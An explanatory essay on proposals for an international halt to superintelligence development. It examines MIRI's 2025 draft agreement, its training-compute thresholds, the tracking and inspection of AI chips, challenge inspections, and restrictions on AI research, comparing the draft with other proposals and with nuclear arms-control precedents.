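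It is hard to regulate a machine whose design nobody knows, so the aviation analogy is fair to that extent. A limit on training compute might ban harmless models and miss the dangerous one. But aviation became safe partly because investigators could study crashes. If Yudkowsky is right that nobody would survive the first failure of a superintelligence, nobody would be left to study it, and the analogy fails on a point central to the case for a ban. LeCun's side has to argue that early failures would be survivable, or that superintelligence is far enough away for people to learn from weaker systems first.

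Bostrom argues against waiting until the danger is obvious, because international agreements can take decades to negotiate and the time between a clear warning and a catastrophe might be short. This is a decent argument for preparing inspections and treaties early, but a much weaker one for attacking a data center over a danger that is still hypothetical.

### Would better defenses be enough?

Mindplex argues that the only workable protection against a bad superintelligence is a good one, which could detect and neutralize rogue systems much as antivirus software deals with viruses. Bostrom also favors developing protective technologies before dangerous ones where possible, but he says this does not solve the problem if attack still has the advantage over defense once both are fully developed.

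A more basic objection from proponents of a ban is that nobody knows how to build a good superintelligence to defend against dangerous ones. If they are right, the defender would be as dangerous as the systems it was meant to stop. The defensive plan looks much better, and the case for a ban weaker, if developers can control such systems fairly reliably. Mindplex also warns that if superintelligence is outlawed, "only outlaws will develop it", which proponents of force would accept as a reason to enforce the ban against outlaws.

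### Does a 10% risk justify the same measures as certainty?

Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. They point out that governments already impose strict safety rules on nuclear power and other industries to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. This is a persuasive argument for strict regulation, and probably for a treaty. But nuclear safety rules mostly cost money, while enforcing a ban against a nuclear-armed holdout could start a war, which is why several readers of Yudkowsky's essay said their verdicts depended on the odds. Bostrom similarly says that his hypothesis supports stronger surveillance and global governance roughly in proportion to the probability that it is true.

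Bostrom's variation on the first atomic test illustrates the difficulty with the lower number. He imagines that physicists had found a 1% chance that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, and that they needed ten more years to settle the question. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait.

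Lower estimates of the danger weaken the justification for enforcing a halt by force, but they also make force more likely to be needed. If every government were certain that superintelligence would kill everyone, a coalition would have a strong justification for force, but few governments would need to be forced. If governments put the risk at 5% or 10%, the coalition should expect more holdouts, some of which will have read the same expert surveys and decided that the risk is worth taking.

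## What does MIRI's 2025 draft agreement forbid?

In the first article of Scher and colleagues' draft, each member promises not to develop or deploy superintelligence "by any means", to stop anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so, and to avoid work that would materially advance towards it. Members must also help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop non-parties. Only members may own or operate the chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised.

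Under the draft's terms, a state loses more by staying out than by joining. A member can keep its data centers under inspection and run today's AI models in them, while a non-party is not supposed to have such data centers at all. Scher and colleagues modeled their first article on that of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which is much milder. It commits the nuclear powers not to hand over weapons or help other states get them. Scher and colleagues consider that too weak for a technology that nobody can be allowed to build even once.

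Taiwan, where TSMC is based, would be hard to admit as a member alongside China because its status is disputed, but a literal reading of Article I would bar a non-member from running its own chip factories. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States.

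### Who has to prove what

Nobody can test a half-trained model against the draft's definition of superintelligence. Under Article II, members must therefore assume that a project aims to build superintelligence if it breaks the draft's limits on training without authorization from the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), the draft's inspectorate.

Because of that clause, a government accusing another only has to show that the run was over the limit and that the CTB had not approved it, rather than what the developers intended or what their model could do. Suppose a member secretly trains a drug discovery model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Article II offers no way to rebut the presumption, even if the model's purpose is innocent. The member could have asked the CTB for approval before the run, because the CTB can authorize exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

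The draft permits coercion against activities "aimed at" developing superintelligence, and an unauthorized training run over the limit would automatically count as one. This presumption seems fair enough between members, who have accepted it and can apply for exceptions, but it is harder to justify against a country that has not joined.

The draft partly settles what would happen to a large computing cluster used for weather forecasting, which Yudkowsky's essay left open. The limits apply only to training runs, so they would not restrict a conventional weather simulation, however large. But the chips would still have to be kept in a monitored facility, and a country that had not joined the agreement could not have them.

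### The limits on training

Article IV prohibits training with more than 10^24 FLOP, which the draft calls the Strict Threshold. DeepSeek-R1 used about four times that amount and Grok 4 about 500 times. A hundred thousand H100s running at full speed would reach the limit in less than three hours. The draft would therefore stop developers from training models close to the size of their current ones, which is much stricter than freezing AI development at its present scale.

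Scher and colleagues would rather have limited models' capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training. They set a low limit on training scale because nobody knows what scale is dangerous, and because setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They describe their figures as best guesses that "should still be treated only as guesses".

Better algorithms could also let developers train more capable models without exceeding a low limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. After a little under six years at that rate, a developer could match Grok 4's capabilities without crossing the Strict Threshold, unless the draft's restrictions on research slowed progress.

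A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP covers further training of models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using those models, but they think governments can prevent large changes to them.

Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which listed by name the warships each navy had to scrap, as a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have. Their draft doesn't require anyone to scrap existing models. A company could finish training a giant model the day before the agreement took effect and keep running it afterwards. Scher and colleagues recognize that this is only safe if the halt comes before anyone has trained a model that is dangerous merely to run. After that, governments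 would have to control inference too, which would be more intrusive. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that running existing models already poses a risk of serious hacking, though not of anything close to extinction.

A developer needs permission to train a model with between 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, and 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, so a hobbyist is unlikely to exceed the threshold by accident. The developer must give the CTB its code, supervised access to its data, and an estimate of the computation, and may use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both consent in writing. A French university that wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP, for example, would need American and Chinese approval. The CTB can also ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if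 it sees something worrying.

### Two governments with a veto

An Executive Council runs the agreement. Its only members at first are the United States and China, and according to MIRI's summary they may remain the only ones. The Council sets policy and the budget, which its members fund, and appoints the CTB's Director-General for a four-year term. It can invite other countries to its debates, but they can't vote unless it admits them as members. Any proactive decision needs consensus, and either government can veto what the CTB does.

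The Director-General has one substantial independent power, which is to lower the Strict Threshold without the Council's prior approval. If researchers find a method that needs only a tenth of the usual computation, and waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can cut the threshold to 10^23 FLOP the same day. The new limit lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

Scher and colleagues say the consensus rule protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax it. But the rule also makes the agreement hard to tighten. A fixed limit becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve, so deadlock benefits any government that wants looser rules.

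A bigger weakness is that the Council must also agree to any challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site), so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Presumably either could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement. To compensate, the draft has both countries run their own intelligence efforts and requires the CTB to give them everything it learns. This arrangement is probably realistic, since neither government is likely to accept inspectors it cannot refuse. But the formal procedures would work much better against third countries than against the two countries most able to build superintelligence.

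Members outside the Council have little say over later changes. Under Article XIV, an amendment takes effect once the Council agrees on it. Other members can make suggestions and attend a review conference every three years, but they cannot vote an amendment down. Brazil, for example, could join and be bound by rather different terms a few years later. It could leave, but only after giving up its large chip clusters.

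### How the draft differs from two others

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a similar limit two years earlier. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has another draft, which shares long identical passages with the MIRI text and is apparently an earlier version of it.

| | Miotti | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Scher and colleagues |
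|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for existing models) | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for existing models) |
| Lower limit | 10^21 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Training between the limits | Developers must show that they follow regulations and safeguards | An agency reviews each run; 30 days' silence means approval | American and Chinese inspectors must approve each run |
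| Governing body | Left to later negotiation | Council of 15, usually by majority | United States and China, by consensus |
| Amendments | Yearly conferences discuss changes to the limits | Need acceptance by every member | Need agreement in the Council |
| Suspected violations | Members report them to the UN Security Council | Sanctions, with force as a last resort | Sanctions, with force as a last resort |

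The upper limit stayed at 10^24 FLOP between 2023 and 2025. If algorithms improved threefold a year, that much computation could do in 2025 what would have taken about nine times as much in 2023, so the same limit had become more permissive. Miotti's treaty is also stricter about existing models. It prohibits possessing or using any system above the limit, as well as developing one, so on its face governments would have to switch off GPT-4 and everything larger. That would deal with dangerous models that already exist, but it would also take away products that many people use.

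The proposal on the book's website would give power to more countries. The council of its International Superintelligence Agency would have seats for the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states. A majority of the council could order a challenge inspection, so no country could block one alone. According to the annotations, an agency this centralized requires more trust between governments, and one alternative is to start with only the United States and China. Scher and colleagues choose that alternative in their draft. This should make the agreement easier to negotiate, but Britain, France and Russia would lose their guaranteed seats and smaller states would lose their votes.

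The enforcement provisions changed most after 2023. Under Miotti's article on enforcement, each state would build its own means of enforcing the treaty and declare its large concentrations of chips. The article doesn't mention force. Suspected violations go to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members could veto a response. Both 2025 drafts, in almost the same words, let a member act against a violator, by military means if necessary.

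### How long would the ban last?

The MIRI draft has no expiry date, and Scher and colleagues think the halt might need to last for decades. They suggest several conditions for lifting it. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend, would need a years-long record of solving problems and an established consensus that their methods work for superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Leaders might also want answers to mass unemployment and the concentration of power. Ending the ban would presumably take an amendment, so either the United States or China could keep it in place indefinitely.

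The track-record condition is hard to reconcile with Scher and colleagues' expectation that the hardest problems will appear only when a failure would be irreversible. If they are right, years of success with models below the Strict Threshold would be weak evidence that the same methods work on a superintelligence. The monitored project might address this by making its models more capable in small steps, but it would still eventually have to take the risk that the ban is meant to prevent.

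Scher and colleagues allow that a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially. Some people think a short pause would be enough because AI could do the alignment research itself. Scher and colleagues say relying on such a plan would be irresponsible, though they don't say it must fail. They argue that early systems may not be good enough at the research, and that more capable ones may not be trustworthy.

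### Six stages to a halt, and beyond it

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign the whole agreement at once. They sketch one possible path, which they call hypothetical:

1. The United States and China pledge not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips and research.
2. They open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important systems, and warn each other about major training runs.
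3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of checking how chips are used.
4. They put the agreement into force.
5. Governments use the time to work on alignment, misuse and the social effects of AI.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

The last stage shows that the draft would postpone superintelligence and not renounce it forever.

The stages have no dates, and slow progress through them could make the limits useless. The 1991 START nuclear treaty took nine years of on-and-off negotiation. If the third stage took as long, and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, developers would need only about a twenty-thousandth of the original computation to reach the same capability by the time the limits took effect. Scher and colleagues expect negotiators to lower the limits if necessary, but they doubt that anyone could monitor the ordinary computers that a limit that low would cover.

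Scher and colleagues say that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. In the abstract they published in an AI conference's proceedings in July 2026, they still concede that political will is lacking. MIRI replies that many policies lack support until a crisis or a near miss changes people's minds. That is true of some policies, but many others never gain support. The Hugging Face attack was arguably such a near miss, but neither the British government nor Trump has come to support a ban.

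The United States would also lose its technological lead under the agreement, as Scher and colleagues concede, and industry and financial markets would suffer losses. American companies could keep running the models they had already trained, so the lead would not disappear immediately. But they could no longer use their much larger stock of chips to extend it, and China would gain a veto over what they trained next.

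## How would the world's AI chips be found and watched?

Washington and Beijing would probably each reject such terms unless they could check that the other was complying. Scher and colleagues propose to do this mostly by monitoring hardware, with some surveillance of researchers. Governments would find existing AI chips, move them to places that inspectors can visit, track new ones from the factory, and check that none is being used to train a model over the limit.

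Each government would search its own territory for AI chips, and the others would then have to verify that it had searched honestly. Verification would be harder than the search, because a government can order its companies to hand over their records and prosecute them if they lie, but its rivals have to consider that the government itself may be hiding something.

### Finding the chips that already exist

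Article V of the draft gives each member 120 days to locate every covered chip cluster in its territory and send the CTB a register of them, with locations, quantities and serial numbers. The member must then update the register at least every 90 days.

The search would start with compulsory reporting. Anyone who owned more than 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster would have to declare them, and officials would compare the declarations with several years of sales records from chip companies, server makers and distributors. A company that bought 5,000 chips and declared 3,000 would have to account for the other 2,000. Scher and colleagues think the records would help expose even classified state projects, because these have probably bought chips through traceable channels at some point.

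Sales records are much less useful for finding smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. They suggest that police monitor the black market and the repair trade and run sting operations, and that governments pay owners to hand in chips, including broken ones that could be repaired.

Satellites and electricity data can help find the larger sites. A data center with more than 10,000 H100s usually has its own substation and gives off enough heat to show up in thermal images. Inspectors could also visit other places that use a lot of power, such as aluminium smelters, to check that nobody has turned them into data centers.

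People who build or run a secret site may also report it. Article X prohibits retaliation against whistleblowers, voids any non-disclosure agreement that would silence them, and promises asylum to them and their families.

Scher and colleagues would start with the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find and could exceed the training limit soonest. Their times below assume the chips run at half their top speed, using 8-bit numbers.

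| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | When monitoring should begin |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Except for the very largest clusters, each deadline falls at about the time a cluster of that size could first have finished a prohibited run. But the schedule is hard to reconcile with Article V, which allows 120 days for every covered cluster, including those that Scher and colleagues expect to take up to two years to find.

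Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are counted in China's total, and the rest belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI has matched only 15% of the chips to the facilities that house them. But it looked only for large sites and had no legal powers, so a search by governments with subpoenas and spies should do much better.

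Even if inspectors found 99.9% of the 20.2 million chips, about 20,000 would remain. If those were as fast as H100s and somebody gathered them in one place, they could reach the training limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours at the speeds assumed in the table. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. But the same 20,000 chips would need nearly ten months to match the computation used to train Grok 4. The low limit therefore leaves time to respond, because a hidden project could break it long before catching up with the models of 2025, at least with that year's algorithms.

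### Why the limit is 16 chips

The limit on unmonitored clusters comes from the limits on training. A well-run training job might use about half of an H100's full 16-bit speed, so sixteen H100s perform

16 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 8 × 10^15 operations a second.

At that rate they take about 15 days to reach the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP and about four years to reach the Strict Threshold, which is a hundred times higher. Scher and colleagues calculate about a week for the first and two years for the second, because an H100 works roughly twice as fast with 8-bit numbers and their draft counts each 8-bit operation in full.

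Within a week or two, someone with sixteen chips could thus complete a run that needs permission without being noticed. A prohibited run would take years, which Scher and colleagues call "somewhat impractical". That seems fair for a company, whose model would be badly out of date by the end, but the delay might not deter a patient government, since the ban could last for decades.

A lower limit would lengthen these times. Scher and colleagues say a limit of eight chips might be necessary, and Yudkowsky and Soares give the same number in their book. But smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think a data center with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 is probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The limit of sixteen is a compromise between what would be safe and what anyone could enforce. It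 also spares nearly all hobbyists, since very few own half a million dollars' worth of chips.

The rule covers chips in the same building, chips joined by a link faster than 25 gigabits a second, and chips anywhere that work together on one job. Three servers with eight H100s each in the same building would count as a covered cluster, even if they weren't connected.

### Moving chips into monitored buildings

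Most large data centers would stay where they are and keep their present owners, with inspectors and monitoring equipment added. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would generally have to move. A university with 200 chips, for example, would send them to a larger site and use them over the internet, much as it might already rent computing from a cloud company. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could use its power to take private property for public use, with compensation.

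After that, nobody could move the chips without telling the CTB at least 14 days ahead and getting its approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. The draft suggests that inspectors be able to reach any covered cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. The CTB could tell a member to use fewer sites if there were too many to watch.

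Continuous surveillance of hundreds of industrial sites has a precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear programs stay civilian, monitors more than 700 declared facilities with some 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Military and intelligence data centers would be harder to monitor. Article VII allows less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites and more automated monitoring, a concession that both governments would surely insist on. But a rival would be most suspicious of these sites, and the automated methods are the least mature.

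### Following new chips from the factory

Under Article VI, inspectors would track each new AI chip from the manufacture of its logic and memory, through packaging and sale, to its installation in a declared cluster. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Executive Council could also cap yearly production to keep members from stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement.

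Members could normally sell chips to one another, but selling chip-making machines to another member would need the Council's unanimous consent. The rule for machines is stricter because a country that joined, acquired a chip industry and then withdrew could make new chips for a long time, while any chips it had bought would last only a few years. Sales of chips or machines to non-members would usually be refused.

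Tracking chips is probably the most practical part of the scheme. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that it would work with today's supply chain, partly because nobody can currently build a secret factory capable of making frontier chips, and because governments could halt production if tracking failed. But they considered only technical feasibility, not law, commerce or sovereignty. China's chip industry is growing, and the Chinese government would have to let foreign inspectors into it.

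Governments could try some of the methods under export controls, without a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) discusses video inspections of data centers, requests that a buyer return randomly chosen chips at short notice, and checks on how fast a chip answers messages from servers at known locations. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so if a reply arrives within a hundredth of a second, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometers from the server.

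### Checking what the chips are doing

Chips in a declared building could still be training a prohibited model. Article VII lets the CTB use inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and devices on the chips. Some of these devices would let the Council switch a chip off remotely. Operators would declare the work their chips had done, and inspectors could rerun part of it to check the result. If these measures did not give enough assurance, the operator would have to turn the chips off.

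*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes an approach called compute accounting. Inspectors add up the hours that a site's chips were available, subtract the hours they can confirm were spent on permitted work, and check whether the remaining hours would be enough for a violation. A single H100 would need about 560,000 hours to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP at 16-bit precision and half its peak speed. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 92% of them to rule out a prohibited run of that size. With 100,000 chips, they would have to account for more than 99%.

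A cruder method requires less knowledge of what the chips are computing. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data about changes to its weights, but a chip that answers a user's question sends out only a little text. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow connections between each group and everything else. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to the owner's code. The method works only if training continues to need fast connections, which is one reason the draft restricts research into training methods that don't.

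These checks are meant to catch training. Scher and colleagues say it is much harder to confirm that an existing model is not doing something dangerous, such as helping to design a better one. In August 2025, they thought models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. Models have improved a lot since then, and every further delay makes inspection harder.

### How much of this works today?

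Scher and Thiergart say physical inspections could begin immediately if governments let the inspectors in. Inspectors would count the chips, install cameras and make sure no chips were removed. But most of the other methods in their survey need years of research first. For instance, rerunning declared work to check it requires a data center that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which they call "a tall order".

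Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reach similar conclusions in a RAND working paper that has not had formal peer review. They describe six ways of detecting violations:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
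- ordinary intelligence work.

The last three need little preparation. Violators could probably get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress, though Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to address every problem they identified. They hope that each method could eventually verify compliance largely on its own. If three methods each miss half of all violations and fail independently, all three will miss only one violation in eight. But whistleblowing and interviews both depend on how loyal the staff are to the project, so they would tend to fail together, and the share of violations missed could be considerably higher.

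Baker and colleagues also limited their study to work that uses thousands of chips for several months, so their cautious optimism doesn't apply to a cluster of 17 chips.

Progress on secure chips has been slow. In 2025 Scher and colleagues repeated a 2024 estimate that good on-chip monitoring was two to five years away, because they knew of no significant progress since then. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about a tamper-resistant processor that engineers could attach to existing chips, and one version might take less than two years to design and test. Some newer work tries to avoid trusting the chips at all. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes watching the connection between a whole data center and the outside world, which leaves inspectors with far fewer points to monitor.

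Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements, including the MIRI draft and the 2025 Oxford Martin report by Harack and colleagues. Seven of the eight, including the Oxford Martin report, call for on-site inspectors. They found that the proposals focus more on chips already under supervision than on finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of the system to fail as dangerous clusters get smaller. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also acknowledges that checks on monitored chips reveal nothing about small secret data centers.

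Until the technology improves, governments could rely on a large corps of inspectors or have the chips switched off. Either would probably work at the declared sites, but switching off the chips would conflict with the draft's aim of letting people keep using the AI they already have.

### Inspections at a day's notice

Members would look for undeclared sites mainly with their own spies and satellites, known in arms control as national technical means. Article X forbids members from interfering with one another's satellites and similar systems, or hiding things from those systems. A member with credible evidence of a suspicious site can ask for a challenge inspection, modeled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

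Once the Executive Council approves the inspection by consensus, the host country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. In the meantime, other members can watch the site, and their officials can search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the host and the country that requested the inspection must accept the inspectors, and no country has to undergo more than 20 such inspections a year unless the Council changes the number.

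A day is probably too little time to empty a large data center while foreign officials are searching the trucks, but it may be enough to move a small cluster. Twenty inspections a year should be enough to follow up a few good intelligence leads but far too few to search a country the size of China or the United States for small clusters.

### Can anyone prove that nothing is hidden?

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union argued over a similar number: how many on-site inspections to allow each year under a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the doubtful sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven, according to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026). They had other disagreements too, and the talks on a full ban failed. The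 treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

No scientist had calculated that either three or seven inspections would be enough. Daley argues that each figure was a political judgment about how much doubt a government could live with. A ban on AI would require the same kind of judgment. Suppose a search has an 80% chance of finding a secret site of 1,000 chips if one exists, and it finds nothing. A government that had put the chance of such a site at 10% should now put it at about 2%. A more suspicious government that began at 50% should still put it at about 17%, which may well be too high for a country that has halted its own program.

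The best reply is that large data centers are easier to see than most weapons. A nuclear warhead fits in a truck, but a site like the one in New Carlisle uses more than a gigawatt of power. If a search would find such a site 99% of the time and finds nothing, even the suspicious government should lower its estimate that one exists to about 1%. Daley accepts that data centers and their power supplies are visible, and considers monitoring training one of the more straightforward tasks. But Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Clusters below that limit are hard to detect, as were underground nuclear tests in 1963, when the test ban treaty left them out. Scher and colleagues cite that treaty as a precedent for fitting an agreement to what its members can verify, yet their draft agreement covers small clusters.

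Daley mainly worries that solving one problem can worsen another. Inspectors who see enough to reassure a rival may also see military or commercial secrets, but limiting what they see leaves more doubt. Better analysis of the data catches more cheating but also reveals more secrets, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use any remaining doubt to demand more access. The agreement he discusses is milder than MIRI's because it would let both countries continue to develop AI if they declared their large training runs. A ban would presumably need more assurance, because a country that has stopped has more to lose if the other cheats.

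Cryptography might ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy. Lawfare describes techniques that let one country run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is genuine, without showing it the data. American inspectors might use these to confirm that a Chinese training run was under the limit without learning how the model worked. But the proof would cover only the data China chose to run the program on, so it would not reveal a hidden site.

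*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) says the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political rather than technical, and advises people who work on AI not to plan around the worst case. That advice is sensible for most treaties. The IAEA, for example, aims to detect the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material in time and can tolerate some uncertainty about the rest. The advice is hard for Scher and colleagues to take because they believe a single violation could kill everyone. People who think the danger is smaller could accept a much less complete search.

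Better algorithms would make the search harder. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a job that takes 1,000 chips when the agreement begins would take about 12 after four years, and the draft lets anyone keep 12 chips without supervision. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict the research that produces those algorithms.

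## Why would research be banned too, and can that be policed?

Scher and colleagues would restrict research into AI algorithms and chips, because progress in either would weaken the draft's other limits. Without a research ban, how long those limits would last depends mainly on how fast algorithms improve, and estimates of that differ widely.

### How soon could sixteen chips match Grok 4?

Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could keep without supervision, perform about 2.5 × 10^23 operations in a year at half their 16-bit speed. Training Grok 4 took roughly 5 × 10^26, about 2,000 times as many. Suppose that better algorithms divide the computation needed for a given capability by r every year. A one-year run on sixteen chips is then enough to match Grok 4 after

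ln 2,000 / ln r years.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of r. Based on more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, it found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This is the threefold yearly fall that the MIRI draft relies on. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage of training, and leaves out later fine-tuning and prompting techniques, which can also make a model much more capable.

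Two estimates from December 2025 are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the results of 38 benchmarks on a single scale and estimated about sixfold a year. Their range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50, largely because they had only three families of Llama models to infer how much extra computation improves capability. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some level of capability with less computation than any earlier model. It estimates 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the author averaged the results. The author expected about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

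| Yearly fall in computation needed | Years until 16 H100s can match Grok 4 | Years until they can match a model that needs 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7 | 13 |
| 6-fold | 4 | 8 |
| 16-fold | 3 | 5 |
| 60-fold | 2 | 4 |

The last column is included because Grok 4 is not a superintelligence, and nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would need. Even a thousandfold margin adds only a few years at any of these rates.

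These figures are only indicative, mainly because the gains seem to depend on the size of the training run. The historical trend implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without the period's main innovations, added estimates from other studies, and could account for a gain of less than 100-fold at that scale. Most of the rest seems to come from changes that help more as runs get larger, above all the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, on which modern language models are based. In their experiments, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

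A hundredfold gain over eleven years is about 1.5-fold a year, and at that pace sixteen H100s would take nearly two decades to match Grok 4. But the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and a year's training on sixteen H100s would be a far bigger run, so the right rate for a hidden cluster is probably between this one and the higher estimates.

The same formula gives a rough target for a research ban. To keep sixteen chips from matching Grok 4 within thirty years, governments would have to hold efficiency gains to about 29% a year, or one doubling every 2.75 years instead of every eight months. They could fail to prevent some discoveries and still meet that target, but they would have to stop most of the progress.

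### Would a shortage of chips slow the research anyway?

Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, found that limiting chips would probably not restrict research enough, even though researchers need chips to test their ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the computing power used to develop each. About half could have been developed with eight or fewer H100 chips. All the experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations in total, which sixteen H100s at half speed could do in under an hour and a half.

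Barnett counted only published experiments. Including failed attempts and later tests on large models would raise the true requirement, though researchers short of chips would presumably use them less wastefully. He also gave every innovation equal weight. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that most of the gains come from a few innovations that help mainly in large training runs, chip limits would slow progress more than Barnett's count suggests. The computation used to develop new innovations has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a limit that would have stopped few past innovations might stop more future ones.

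Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years' progress at the historical rate. Another such discovery might come with little warning. Somebody might also find a very different approach to AI that runs on ordinary computers, and counting AI chips would then be of little use.

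### What researchers could no longer do

Article VIII of the draft restricts four kinds of work:

- better methods of training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities or dramatically cut the computation it needs
- methods of training across scattered sites outside the monitored facilities, or of evading the training limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips and their components
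- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A Research Controls division within the CTB would label each restricted activity Controlled or Banned. Governments would monitor controlled research and let the division review it. They would have to prevent banned research at home and could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. If a company in one country hired a programmer in another to operate chips in a third, all three governments would be responsible. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modeling, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general capabilities.

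The Director-General's emergency power to lower the training limit for thirty days also covers the definition of restricted research, so a legal project could become restricted overnight.

If an inspector found a training run above 10^22 FLOP using a method not on the CTB's approved list, that would be evidence of restricted research as well as a reason to stop the run. The list would make it hard to test a new algorithm at scale on monitored chips, but it would not apply to smaller runs, where much early testing happens.

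### Keeping track of the people

Under Article IX, each member would have a domestic agency keep in touch with researchers who work near the boundary and punish those who cross it. The agency would also provide a secure way to report restricted discoveries made by accident. American and Chinese officials could interview current and former researchers, with the researcher's own government allowed to observe. They could also monitor where these people worked and place auditors inside high-risk organizations, such as companies that used to develop AI. For example, an engineer who left a California AI company for a robotics firm might have to explain the new job to a Chinese official.

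How intrusive this would be depends on whom the agencies watched. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They counted 2,708 contributors credited on six models and allowed for companies that publish no such lists. The group that matters most may number only in the hundreds. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, roughly a million work for the main hardware companies, and several million to tens of millions have basic technical skills in AI.

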